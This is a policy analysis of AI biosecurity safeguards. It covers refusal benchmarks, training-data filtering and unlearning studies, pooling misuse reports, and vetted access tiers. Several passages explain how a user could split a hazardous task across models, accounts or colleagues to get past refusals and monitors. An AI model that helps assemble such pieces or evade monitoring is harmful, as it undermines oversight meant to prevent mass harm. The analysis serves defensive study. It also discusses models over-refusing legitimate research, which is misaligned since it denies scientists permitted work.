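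SecureBio's *Trends in Biology* dashboard could now support a better estimate. It covers nine companies' models over more than three years, and SecureBio says it includes a biology index built by the same method as Epoch's general index. But even a biology index is an average, so it doesn't show whether any open model can do part C, which is all that a person missing part C needs to know.

### Futile, or a few months' protection?

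SecureBio writes that even the most robust safeguards offer "little practical security" if capable and permissive open models are freely available. This seems right for any part of a task that an open model answers correctly, because a company that locks that part makes its model less useful to honest users and stops only people who don't look elsewhere.

The partition still protects whatever only the most capable model can do. Suppose a closed model can first do a task in January and an open model catches up in May. Restricting access to that task is useful until May. By then, the company's newest model can probably do something else that no open model can, so the partition still has something to protect, even though no single capability stays protected for long.

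The disagreement is mostly about what the company's model can do that other sources can't. If its lead over open models is slight, the partition has little to protect, as the tests of split questions suggested. But if it can do steps that no other source can, locking one of those steps can hold back the whole task. BioTIER can't settle this without scores for answer quality, which SecureBio plans to add. Permitted answers from a guarded model can also improve what an unguarded one produces, so an open model's own score may understate what its user can achieve.

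A patient attacker only has to wait four months for downloadable models to catch up, while RAND (2026) warns that some of the safeguards in its biosecurity strategy will take years to build. But specialists' tests of a locked model give a fair forecast of what people will be able to download a few months later, and governments could use that time to tighten controls on materials.

People also don't always go to the most permissive source. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that users had employed Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and said it had banned and reported accounts. These people could also have used open models. They may have wanted the stronger model, or may not have considered that a company could read their requests. CBS News notes that such oversight is harder with open models, which people can run on their own machines. We therefore see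 people who chose a closed service but not those who avoided one, and can't tell from this case which group is larger. But the case does show that monitoring a closed service catches some people who, according to the futility argument, would have gone elsewhere.

Both conclusions can therefore be true of different parts of the same partition. A company would do well to check each locked part periodically against the best open model. If the open model answers well, the case for keeping the lock is weak; otherwise, the lock probably has some effect. OpenAI made a similar comparison when it assessed gpt-oss, pointing out that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most biology benchmarks. The danger is that if every developer compares its release only with the best model already available, each increase in capability looks small while the total keeps growing.

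### Could companies agree on what to refuse?

Marshall and colleagues want developers to agree on a definition of dangerous biological content and refuse at least what it covers. If every frontier model refuses a question, an attacker gains nothing by switching from one to another.

The four leading closed models together answered about 60% of the dangerous questions. The figures suggest that this would fall to roughly 5% if all four refused what Opus 4.8 refuses. Open models would still answer almost all of the dangerous questions, so the refusals would help only with those that open models get wrong, which may include the most important ones.

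Copying the strictest company would also mean refusing more harmless questions. The strictest Claude models answered between 76% and 89% of the harmless questions, while most of the 52 models answered more than 98%. Most of the harmless questions that the two strictest models refused were close to the dangerous ones, and an honest virologist is likely to ask such questions. These extra refusals may be avoidable, though. Between May and July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on dangerous questions rose by 28 percentage points, while the share of harmless questions it answered barely changed.

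If all companies trained their filters on the same definition, anything it omitted would also be missing from every filter. One theme in BioTIER, which the researchers do not name, accounted for over 40% of the questions that the four strictest models answered when they should have refused. Most of the 52 models answered every question in that theme. The current lack of a shared standard has the small advantage that one company may happen to block what the others missed.

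For split tasks, the bigger limitation is that a baseline covers only what the companies agree to refuse. If every company unlocks A, B and C because each has ordinary uses, a user can still collect the completing set from any of them, even though they all follow the baseline. A baseline stops users from getting a locked part from another company, so it works only if it includes at least one part of each completing set. The companies would have to agree on which part, which would mean discussing dangerous combinations in some detail with their competitors.

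Getting everyone to join is harder still. Harvard's Belfer Center describes companies' safety frameworks as voluntary, non-standardised and vulnerable to competitive pressure. Many developers don't yet measure what a baseline would require them to control. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation standards the paper proposes, and most met none.

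A ban on open models is also unlikely to achieve what agreement can't. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open models. The companies accepted that these carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need the models. Hugging Face, for example, had recently used open models to investigate the attack on its servers after the safeguards on closed ones blocked the work.

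Many of the strongest open models are Chinese. A Pacific Forum brief argues that the United States and China both have an interest in managing the biological risks of open models together. RAND finds that several of its proposed measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. An agreement between a few American companies would still have some value while open models lag behind theirs, but it would not cover many of the models that close the gap.

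### Pooling reports of misuse

If someone gets part of a task from one company and the rest from another, neither company's records contain the whole task. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, Homeland Security Newswire's reprint of the main points of RAND's strategy, describes the signs left by a person who probes different models and approaches several suppliers. Each sign is ambiguous, and they form a pattern only when someone analyses them together. RAND therefore proposes a central system for sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments, which no single organisation could provide.

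Companies could most simply share lists of flagged accounts. In the earlier example, a monitor on a service with 10 million accounts flagged 99 attackers and about 10,000 honest users. Suppose a second company has the same users and an equally accurate monitor. If the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated, 98 attackers and only about 10 honest users would appear on both lists. About 91% of the accounts on both lists would then belong to attackers, compared with 1% of the accounts on either list alone.

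However, the two companies' monitors probably make related mistakes, as with two checks inside one company. If both flag the same biologists, comparing the lists doesn't help. The example also assumes that attackers behave suspiciously on both services. A careful person who sends each company one innocent-looking part appears on neither list, so sharing flags would mainly help against people at least one company has already noticed.

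To catch someone careful enough to avoid being flagged, companies would have to pool unflagged requests, which means nearly everyone's. The privacy objections to one company storing users' histories are stronger here, because a central store of everyone's requests would be a target for thieves and tempting for governments. Companies can use cryptography to find the names that appear on two lists without revealing the others, but this doesn't help if the person isn't on any list. It also requires both companies to know who their users are, and a person can give each company a different identity.

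Competition law also makes coordination difficult, because rivals who exchange information about customers or jointly decide whom to refuse risk being accused of collusion. In 2015 the United States passed a law that protected companies from antitrust claims when they shared signs of cyberattacks, but it may not cover a series of odd biology questions. RAND lists "legal clarification" as something its strategy needs, and the Belfer Center adds that the United States has no comprehensive federal requirement that companies report incidents. A narrow legal protection for sharing reports of suspected biological misuse, but not prices or product plans, seems achievable and would remove one reason for companies to keep quiet.

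Differing policies would remain a problem even if the law were settled. If one company reports that a user triggered its biology filter, that means little to another company that answers the same question for everybody. If companies acted on each other's raw flags, one bad filter could also shut an honest researcher out of every major model at once. Wintermute and colleagues found that many set-ups refused legitimate research at least as often as concealed hazards, usually because of the provider's filters. Companies could avoid much of this trouble by sharing only cases that a person has reviewed, including the reason, and letting each recipient make its own decision. That would mean fewer and slower reports, and a person who needs only three answers may have them all before the first report arrives.

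## Can hazardous and legitimate biology be separated at all?

Every restriction on access to biology assumes that some material is hazardous and that legitimate users can mostly do without it. Specialists disagree about whether such material exists. Some think the dangerous material is a small core that developers can restrict. Others point out that weapons and medicines draw on the same knowledge, or that danger increases gradually, with no natural place to draw a line.

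### A small core

Marshall and colleagues designed BioTIER around the idea of a core. Biomedical research runs to tens of millions of articles, and they argue that only a "tiny fraction" concerns methods that could lead to a catastrophe. They sorted their 542 questions into three sets, each with its own access rule:

| Set | Questions | What it covers | Who should get answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Narrow topics with the highest risk | Nobody, except vetted people testing the safeguards |
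| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including harmless questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

This scheme is attractive because specialists only have to agree on a few narrow topics, rather than classify all of biology, and everything else stays open. After three rounds of review, they agreed on all 542 questions in the benchmark, but it excluded any question without consensus. The benchmark therefore shows that clear cases exist on both sides, but provides little evidence of how many unclear ones lie between them.

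In February 2026, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues applied the same idea to training data in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. They urged governments and funders to restrict a "narrow set of pathogen data". They wanted data to stay open in almost all other fields, and governments to reassess the restrictions regularly. Their proposal built on a call to keep AI from being used for bioweapons, which more than 100 researchers had endorsed after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering.

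*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of the data and carries no restrictions, while the highest is for data that could teach a model how a virus with pandemic potential might become more dangerous.

There is some evidence that a narrow restriction would work. The developers of two biological AI models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain virus data out of the training, and both models did worse on virus tasks as a result. Evo 2 improved when researchers gave it some of the missing kind of data. But the scheme assumes that a model needs data closely related to a capability to acquire it, which may not always be true. Some models already predict a virus's fitness from its genetic sequence alone, without the laboratory measurements that the upper levels are mainly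 meant to protect. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if models can generalise well enough from sequences. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, leaving sensitive data out of one protein model's training did not fully remove the capability.

A narrow restriction can also apply at the wrong time. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia writer who admires the proposal wondered how it would have worked early in that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. That seems right, but it helps only once officials have recognised the outbreak, and sharing may matter most in the days before that. Lifting the restrictions is also hard to reverse, because people who downloaded the data during the emergency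 will still have it afterwards.

### The same work for opposite ends

Anthropic gives two examples of useful research that starts with dangerous material and that no narrow restriction would handle well. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

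Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, told the Financial Times (in an article republished by The Irish Times as *Artificial intelligence*) that the information used to create a bioweapon is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine. If she is right about a particular piece of information, no classifier can help, because honest and hostile users would make the same request. The ceiling that Glukhov and colleagues proved leads to the same conclusion.

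This is a strong argument against sorting biology by subject, but a weaker argument that separation is impossible. The vaccine maker and the attacker share a step but then pursue different goals, and some of what one needs next may be of little use to the other. A hazardous project is inseparable from legitimate work only if *every* part of it has common legitimate uses, and neither the vaccine example nor the captopril example shows that.

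### A gradient and its margin

In a diagram caption, Marshall and colleagues describe the threshold of risk at the edge of their core as "currently a gradient, not a solid line". Of the 24 themes in their harmless set, 10 lie close to the boundary. They also acknowledge that expert classification involves subjective judgement about how much risk is too much, so two virologists could agree on every fact about a question and still disagree about whether a stranger should get the answer.

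Because biology requests range gradually from benign to harmful, a developer has to choose between restricting some benign requests and allowing some harmful ones. Anthropic's safety margin places the boundary within the benign range, so that a harmful request is still restricted if the classifier slightly misjudges it. A better classifier allows a narrower margin, as the August update to Fable 5 showed, but no classifier can eliminate the margin if people disagree about where harmful content begins.

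Biology questions differ in kind as well as in danger, so two developers could be equally cautious overall and still have their models refuse quite different questions. When Marshall and colleagues analysed which questions each of 52 models refused, 61% of the variation came from how often the models refused overall. Another 10% came from the kind of question, mostly whether it was practical or conceptual. Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

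The gradient describes the false blocks well, but it ranks each request separately. A person who splits a task may need only requests from the harmless end, and widening the margin slightly wouldn't block those requests.

### Taking the knowledge out of a model

If hazardous knowledge were separate from other knowledge, it should be possible to leave it out of a model without damaging the rest. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several small language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents about dual-use biology.

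The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used the same filter in the main stage, but in the final stage it sent flagged documents to a classifier, which kept some of them and cut the share removed to 4.96%. All the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

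The filtered models did much worse on the WMDP questions, a proxy for hazardous knowledge. On a version that didn't show the answer options together, they did no better than chance. When researchers tried to teach them the material with up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, the filtered models resisted learning it for more than ten times longer than models with earlier safeguards.

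O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities after filtering, which gives some support to the idea of a core. But they checked for loss with tests of general knowledge, common sense, and high-school and college biology. They left out virology and medical genomics because those topics overlapped too much with the hazardous questions. The result therefore shows that filtering needn't make a model less useful to a historian or a biology student, but not how it would affect the model's usefulness to a virologist.

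The filter also removed far more than a tiny fraction of the data, discarding about one document in twelve from a collection that was mostly general web text. The researchers deliberately erred towards removing too much, and they regard making the filter more precise as a solvable engineering problem. They may be right, but a more precise filter would need a precise definition of what to remove. They used the existing WMDP questions to define this, and say that they did not confront the grey areas of dual-use knowledge.

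Filtering also left the models able to use hazardous information that somebody else supplied. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the right abstract. This is a serious gap for split tasks, because a person can gather pieces of information from other sources and give them to a filtered model, which may be able to work with them even though it could not have provided them.

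A technique called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, stopped the models from using the supplied text. But every defence failed when the researchers combined supplied text with further training. That combination requires a copy of the model, so the risk applies mainly to models that people can download. On a company's own service, the ability to use supplied text could be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a provider could keep dual-use knowledge in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users.

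### Removing it afterwards

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model. Two papers from 2026 suggest that this is difficult because hazardous and harmless knowledge are entangled inside the model.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) compared the internal states of a 14-billion-parameter model just before it answered hazardous biology questions from WMDP and ordinary virology exam questions. On a two-dimensional map of these states, about 43% of the virology questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. If the two kinds had been indistinguishable, the figure would have been about 90%, so the model did partly separate them. The map reduced 5,120 dimensions to two, so questions that overlap on it might be further apart in the full space.

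The overlap had practical consequences. The table shows the percentage of questions the same model answered correctly after different treatments. Guessing would score about 25%, but a model can score lower because a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

| Treatment | Hazardous questions | Biology, virology and non-science questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| Plain refusal training | 1.9 | 47.9 |
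| RMU, an unlearning method | 22.9 | 72.7 |
| Token inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 |

The researchers' own method, token inoculation, keeps the hazardous knowledge in the model. During training, they put a special marker in front of hazardous sentences. They then taught the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and to refuse them when it was absent. The company controls the marker, so the public gets refusals. In 24 training runs, the models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing only the hazardous questions (a correlation of 0.54). This suggests that deleting knowledge can make a safeguard less precise, because a model may need to know the answer to judge whether to withhold it.

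Even so, the method refused 33 of the 166 virology exam questions, compared with 97 for plain refusal training. That is a big improvement, but wrongly blocking one question in five would still frustrate virologists, and real research questions are probably harder to tell from hazardous ones than exam questions are. The method also doesn't protect downloadable models, since anyone with a copy could restore the knowledge.

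Lee and colleagues had to decide how hazardous a sentence should be before they marked it, and their results didn't point to a natural threshold. Marking about 40% of the sentences in a collection of dual-use papers worked best for multiple-choice questions, and about 65% worked best for open-ended ones. Marking fewer let more hazardous answers through in the multiple-choice test, while marking more made the model worse at virology. This roughly fits the gradient view, although the best threshold also depended on which questions the researchers used for training.

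Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tried to protect harmless knowledge during unlearning. His method finds the directions in a model's internal space that harmless questions mostly use and changes the model only in the other directions. In the layers he altered, harmless questions needed on average only 8% of the dimensions, which seemed to leave plenty of room for changes.

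The method helped less than one might expect. Ronchetti tested it on four small models, using cybersecurity knowledge rather than biology. In one model, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 38.4% to 28.1%, while accuracy on a general test fell from 52.4% to 32.3%. Guessing gets 25% on both tests, so the model lost about three-quarters of its above-chance accuracy on each. Another model kept its general ability, and the share of harmful requests it complied with dropped from 17.9% to 1.5%, but its score on hazardous multiple-choice questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. Ronchetti concludes that the method mostly steers a model towards refusing and doesn't erase the facts.

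These experiments, which used small models and substitute questions, show that removing knowledge from a network tends to damage whatever is stored nearby. This is stronger evidence about the tools than about whether the biology itself can be separated. A model can store two facts close together because they share vocabulary, even if a vaccine researcher needs only one of them. A classifier outside the model can block requests for one fact without affecting access to the other, provided it can tell the requests apart.

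### One locked part on every path

A partition can withstand task splitting without separating all hazardous biology from all legitimate biology. It only has to lock at least one part of every completing set, so that no collection of unlocked parts is enough to finish the task. If it leaves even one set fully unlocked, a user can collect the parts of that set and finish. Mathematicians call the locked parts a hitting set.

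Suppose a hazardous task has three completing sets, or paths: {A, B, C}, {A, D} and {D, E, F}. Each part also has legitimate uses, which make up the following shares of all legitimate biology requests:

| Part | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of legitimate requests | 1% | 20% | 15% | 12% | 0.5% | 10% |

If each request concerns at most one part, the shares can be added, and locking all six parts would block 58.5% of legitimate requests. But locking A closes the first two paths and locking E closes the third, so locking A and E is enough and would block 1.5% of them.

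There are five ways to close every path without locking a part unnecessarily. The last column shows how much legitimate use each would block if requests for A made up 25% of that use instead of 1%.

| Parts locked | Cost if A is 1% | Cost if A is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| A and E | 1.5% | 25.5% |
| A and F | 11% | 35% |
| A and D | 13% | 37% |
| C and D | 27% | 27% |
| B and D | 32% | 32% |

If 25% of legitimate requests need A, the least restrictive partition blocks 25.5% of legitimate requests, where before it blocked few. The paths and the other five parts haven't changed, so the increase comes entirely from more honest people needing A.

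The example also shows why the argument about overlap can last so long without either side being wrong. Four of the six parts are in heavy legitimate use, so most of the task looks like ordinary biology. Yet with A at 1%, the task is still easy to separate from legitimate work. Separability depends on whether each hazardous path has a necessary part with little legitimate use, which can't be determined from the total amount of overlap or the size of the dangerous core.

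A developer who followed this reasoning might lock different things from one who used a gradient, because the calculation doesn't require A or E to look dangerous. E might be a technical question that any classifier would score as harmless, but it is worth locking because one path requires it and few honest people need it.

Three complications make real cases harder than the example. One is that other sources may supply a locked part. If a downloadable model can answer A, locking A no longer closes any path, and the best remaining choice is to lock C and D, at 27%. If other sources supply both A and D, no lock on this company's model can close the second path.

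Locking A can also burden a few people heavily, even if A has little legitimate use overall. Suppose all the legitimate requests for A come from one specialty that makes 2% of legitimate biology requests. A lock that blocks 1% of all such requests would then block half of that specialty's requests. Vetting exists largely for people like these specialists, but unlocking A for the vetted tier reopens the first two paths within that tier.

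Finally, a count of requests is a poor measure of value. Venom research is a small field, so a lock on it would have blocked few requests, yet the field led to captopril. A developer could give more weight to requests that matter more, but nobody can know in advance which obscure question will lead to a drug.

### Do such parts exist?

Nobody appears to have published an answer for real biological hazards, and there is good reason not to. An answer would have to list the paths to a weapon and mark the steps each one depends on, which would help people trying to build one.

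BioTIER comes closest to separating hazardous from legitimate biology. Marshall and colleagues recommend that models refuse its Catastrophe Avoidance questions for practically everyone, which implies that hardly anyone has a legitimate need for the answers. If every path to a catastrophe involves at least one of those topics, a partition could withstand task splitting even in the vetted tier. If some path uses only material from the Biomedical DURC set, restricting that material could block the path for the public but not for the researchers who need the material. But the specialists classified questions one at a time and didn't map which ones a given project would require. Their list therefore suggests that some hazardous knowledge is rarely needed for legitimate work, but not that every path to a catastrophe requires such knowledge.

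Other specialists are more tentative. Bloomfield and colleagues describe their data levels as hypotheses that still need testing. Jaime Yassif, who works on biosecurity at NTI, a US non-profit, says a key open question is how broad data restrictions would have to be to stop malicious actors. She asks whether covering data linked to human pathogens would be enough. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Financial Times that scientists had not reached a consensus even on how much risk AI poses in biology.

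Experiments can't easily show that a part of a hazardous project is necessary, because someone would have to attempt the project without that part and fail because it was missing. Steph Guerra of RAND made a related point in The Irish Times, saying that "you can't test biology end to end" because nobody can test a person building a weapon. Specialists could still judge necessity on paper or study it in harmless projects with a similar structure. Both would give weaker evidence than a direct test, but probably better evidence than sorting questions by how alarming they sound.

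Some paths probably include a step that few legitimate users ask about, and specialists who know the path well can probably name it. Other paths probably consist entirely of routine techniques that are dangerous only in combination. Restricting any step in those paths would block a lot of ordinary research, so a developer would have to rely on another safeguard.

The answer can also change over time. A method that three laboratories use this year may be standard in a few years, particularly if AI makes it easier. A's rise from 1% to 25% in the example represents a technique becoming widely used. A developer who locked A when it was rare would face steadily more complaints from honest users, even though the hazard had not changed.

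### Paths nobody has listed

The calculation so far assumed that the developer knew every path. Suppose there is a fourth, {B, F}, that nobody has noticed. The partition that locks A and E leaves both B and F unlocked, so anyone who discovers the path can complete the task. The developer would see nothing wrong in its records, because every classifier would be working as intended.

Once the path was discovered, the best choice would be to lock A and F, which would block 11% of legitimate biology instead of 1.5%. A newly discovered substitute for E would have the same effect as a new path.

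The best argument for a wide margin is that an unknown path does no harm if it happens to include a part that is already locked. Suppose an unknown path has three parts, and the developer has locked a random tenth of all the parts in biology. The chance that at least one of the three is locked is about 27%. If the developer has locked half of all parts, the chance is about 88%, and at nine-tenths it is 99.9%. Real locks aren't random, and a developer who concentrates on dangerous areas should do better than this. But the figures show how much protection a developer loses by cutting a broad lock down to a precise list. Fable 5's original lock would have covered most unknown paths, while a partition that locked only A and E would cover few.

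Even careful specialists can leave gaps in their lists. Most models missed one theme, which Marshall and colleagues could detect only because it was already on their list. They recommend revising the list periodically.

More capable models could make any list go out of date faster. Anthropic says Fable 5 can already outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. A model that can find a new route to a legitimate goal may also find a route around a step that specialists considered unavoidable. Developers could use their own models to search for such routes before release and keep the results under tight control. This would probably uncover some routes the list had missed, but a search that found nothing wouldn't prove that none remained.

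## How should access tiers be designed if tasks can be split?

Narrow restrictions on a model can leave open a way to complete a harmful task, while broad ones shut out the scientists who most need the model. Companies try to avoid this tradeoff by restricting the public tier broadly and giving honest researchers access to the restricted material through a vetted tier. But a vetted person who wants to split a task can also use everything that tier unlocks.

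### What the current programmes rely on

OpenAI's most cautious programme mostly changes which requests are blocked. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, select institutions get more detailed answers about dual-use work, but the safeguards still block anything associated with weaponisation.

OpenAI relies more on choosing who can use GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for life-science research. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the June version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and treats vetted access as the primary safeguard. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI also looks for misuse afterwards and can narrow or revoke a customer's access, but it doesn't use automated monitors to block unsafe answers in real time, as it does on its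 flagship models.

That means relying heavily on the model's own refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes another OpenAI model that occasionally gave potentially hazardous information when it ran without outside filters. This is only indirect evidence about GPT-Rosalind, but it suggests that refusal training alone leaves gaps.

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6 on 30 October. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) as GPT-6 Astra, the company's main model. What differs is which questions it refuses and who may use it. OpenAI tested its models on questions about biological risk:

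| Model | Tier | Questions refused | Correct answers, counting refusals as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Public | 29.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | Vetted | 9.4% | 78.3% |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Vetted | 1.8% | Not reported |

The newer vetted model refuses more than its predecessor did, so OpenAI may have become less willing to rely on vetting alone. The tiers also differ less than one might expect, since Astra answered most of the questions correctly. The public probably gets less help than the table suggests, because OpenAI's real-time monitors can block answers that the model would give.

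As of November 2026, GPT-Rosalind has two tiers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, Research is for frontier biology, while Discovery is for everyday scientific work and has stricter monitoring. A customer approved for Discovery needs a further review to use Research.

A separate programme covers OpenAI's mainline models. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must prove their identity and affiliation, and may use the models only for the work in their approved application. The terms also call for the customer to name someone to watch for insider threats, and to tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected unauthorised access.

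Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted organisations Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. The 30-day retention rule applies to these organisations by default, but Anthropic plans to add an option in which automated monitoring runs on records stored in the customer's own systems. This could suit laboratories with confidential data, but it might make requests from different customers harder to compare.

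| Programme | What it mainly relies on |
|---|---|
| OpenAI special access | Blocking weaponisation, for selected institutions |
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Biology | Approved uses and the customer's own controls |
| Rosalind Discovery | Its own safeguards and stricter monitoring |
| Rosalind Research | Vetting the organisation and its users |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetting and stored records |

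### Who could still split a task?

Suppose the public tier unlocks A and B, the vetted tier also unlocks C, and both tiers refuse the whole task. An outsider who never applies for vetting can collect A and B but not C. The lock on C stops this person. The vetted tier helps only indirectly, by giving honest users another way to get C. If the company later unlocks C for the public, careful vetting no longer protects this task.

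A vetted user can collect all three parts. The model would refuse a request for the whole task, but the company has unlocked each part, so the refusal mainly stops users who carelessly reveal their aim. The remaining protection is that the company knows who the user is and what they said they would do. OpenAI looks for use that is "materially inconsistent" with the customer's approved purpose. Without real-time blocking, though, a user who needs only three answers may get them all before anyone reviews the requests.

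Monitoring should be easier in a small tier because there are fewer false alarms to review. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of honest users, a tier of 20,000 vetted users would have about 20 people to review, compared with about 10,000 on a service with 10 million accounts. The rate would probably be higher among working biologists, but even at 5%, spending 20 minutes on each of the 1,000 people flagged would take about 330 hours, which a company could manage.

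Several vetted users could also divide the parts between them. The AI company can compare their requests if they work for the same organisation, and OpenAI uses organisation-level signs of misuse. But users at different organisations may each have a sound reason to ask for one part. Verifying users' identities doesn't show who later sees the answers, which was the central difficulty in the proof about unlinkable accounts.

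Scientists share results all the time, so a malicious researcher could get the missing part from an unsuspecting colleague, without a conspiracy. A rule against sharing answers outside the approved team would make such requests more conspicuous, but it would also hinder ordinary collaboration.

### The case for access controls

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argued that content filters lack the information they need, because whether a dual-use request is harmful depends on who is asking and why. This can only be inferred from what the user writes, and an attacker can lie. Wybitul therefore wants developers to check things that are harder to fake, such as the user's identity, institutional affiliation or biosafety certificate.

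Under his proposal, specialists would sort sensitive material into categories and choose a check for each. A moderate-risk category might require proof of identity, while a high-risk one might require certification to handle dangerous organisms. When the model began to produce something from a restricted category, the system would look up the user's credentials. It could then answer, refuse while explaining which check was missing, or, in doubtful cases, answer with extra logging.

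Under Wybitul's proposal, the model would refuse the dual-use parts of a split task by default, so an attacker would need credentials rather than a clever way of dividing the question.

He separates two uses of the idea. In the first, the company asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse. Honest users can then either accept the refusal, as they do now, or get verified. This is a strong argument for having a vetted tier, provided the check is strict enough to keep attackers out. But this use doesn't address task splitting, because the parts that are already open stay open.

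The second use puts some of those open parts behind a check, which makes splitting harder but also burdens honest users. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering all pathogen-related questions would affect only 0.85% of queries, and compares this with the roughly 0.5% that Anthropic's classifiers refused by mistake at the time. Anthropic later measured a refusal rate of 0.05% for an improved version, which makes the comparison less favorable to the rule. But a one-off check is much less of a burden than a refusal, at least for people who can pass it.

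The proposal also needs a reliable way to tell which category an answer belongs to. Ordinary classifiers could do this, but Wybitul suggests storing each category's knowledge in a separate module inside the model. The system would detect when a module switched on and check the user's credentials. An attacker who kept a module off would also lose access to its knowledge. The design is appealing, but nobody has tested it for this purpose.

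The main gap in the argument is that credentials are good evidence of who somebody is but weaker evidence of what they intend. Two virologists with the same certificate would get the same answers, even if one of them had a hostile purpose. Wybitul also accepts that some harmful knowledge may split into parts that are each essential to harmless work. In those cases, his system would have to give every part to anyone with the right certificate.

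### Insiders, stolen accounts and excluded laboratories

Even very good vetting may let in a few malicious people if the tier is large. Suppose one vetted user in 100,000 would misuse their access. A tier of 20,000 users would then have about an 18% chance of including at least one, and a tier of 200,000 would have about an 86% chance. The rate is invented, but the real one isn't zero if the FBI was right that a researcher at a US Army biodefense lab mailed the 2001 anthrax letters.

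The terms of Trusted Access for Biology rely on the customer to guard against misuse by insiders. They list periodic reviews of who has access, separation of duties for privileged roles, and background checks where appropriate. These are sensible precautions against a rogue employee, but they work less well if the person in charge is malicious. In OpenAI's plan for academic laboratories, for example, the head of the laboratory or a designated lead manages access, so if that person were malicious, OpenAI would have to catch them through its own monitoring.

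The 24-hour rule helps with stolen accounts only once the customer suspects something, and someone with a stolen password could ask three questions in a few minutes. The thief would also inherit the owner's good record, so monitoring that is more lenient with established users would be more lenient with the thief. A sudden departure from the approved project might reveal the theft, unless the project needs the same parts.

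OpenAI closes one easy way around its vetting by barring customers from sharing credentials or offering GPT-Rosalind to outsiders through their own products. Otherwise, a reseller's customers would reach the model through a vetted organisation, and OpenAI might not be able to tell those customers apart.

Strict conditions also exclude honest people. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reported that access in April was limited to qualified enterprise customers in the United States. OpenAI's later *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* describes the model as available to eligible organisations worldwide, but the special plan for academic laboratories is still only for US universities. University laboratories elsewhere have to get access through a business agreement.

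An institution's size can matter as much as nationality. A drug company can appoint someone to monitor insider threats, but a four-person laboratory may have nobody to spare. Wybitul recommends manual approval for researchers who can't get the usual certificates, and help from regional authorities. This would be fairer but slower, and the AI company's reviewers would be easier to deceive if they didn't know the local institutions.

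Excluding these researchers also reduces safety. Some will turn to downloadable models, which nobody monitors, and others may borrow a colleague's login. Both make the records less useful for finding split tasks. Admitting more laboratories lets a company monitor more honest users and strengthens its case for broad restrictions on public access, but it also gives access to more insiders who might misuse it.

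People also disagree about who should make this choice. Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, a Bulgarian account of a TIME article, quotes Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns for AI regulation, comparing the present arrangement to letting companies decide how much pollution may go into drinking water. James Diggans, who handles biosecurity at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, called the refusals researchers meet frustrating but thought they were the right decision. Both could be right. Public rules on eligibility and a right of appeal would address part of Leahy's complaint without opening the restricted material to everyone.

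### What each remedy restores

Access tiers based on capability are safe against task splitting only if certain assumptions hold, and each of the main remedies is meant to make one of those assumptions true again.

| Remedy | Assumption it restores | Who could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the rare necessary parts | The unlocked parts are not enough | Someone with an unlisted path, or another source for the locked part |
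| Authorise a whole project | The company knows what the parts are for | Someone with a convincing cover project |
| Verify identity | The company can link one person's requests | Accomplices who pool their answers |
| Review accumulated work | Somebody looks at the parts together | Someone who finishes before the review |
| Control materials | Written answers are not enough | Someone who already has what the work requires |

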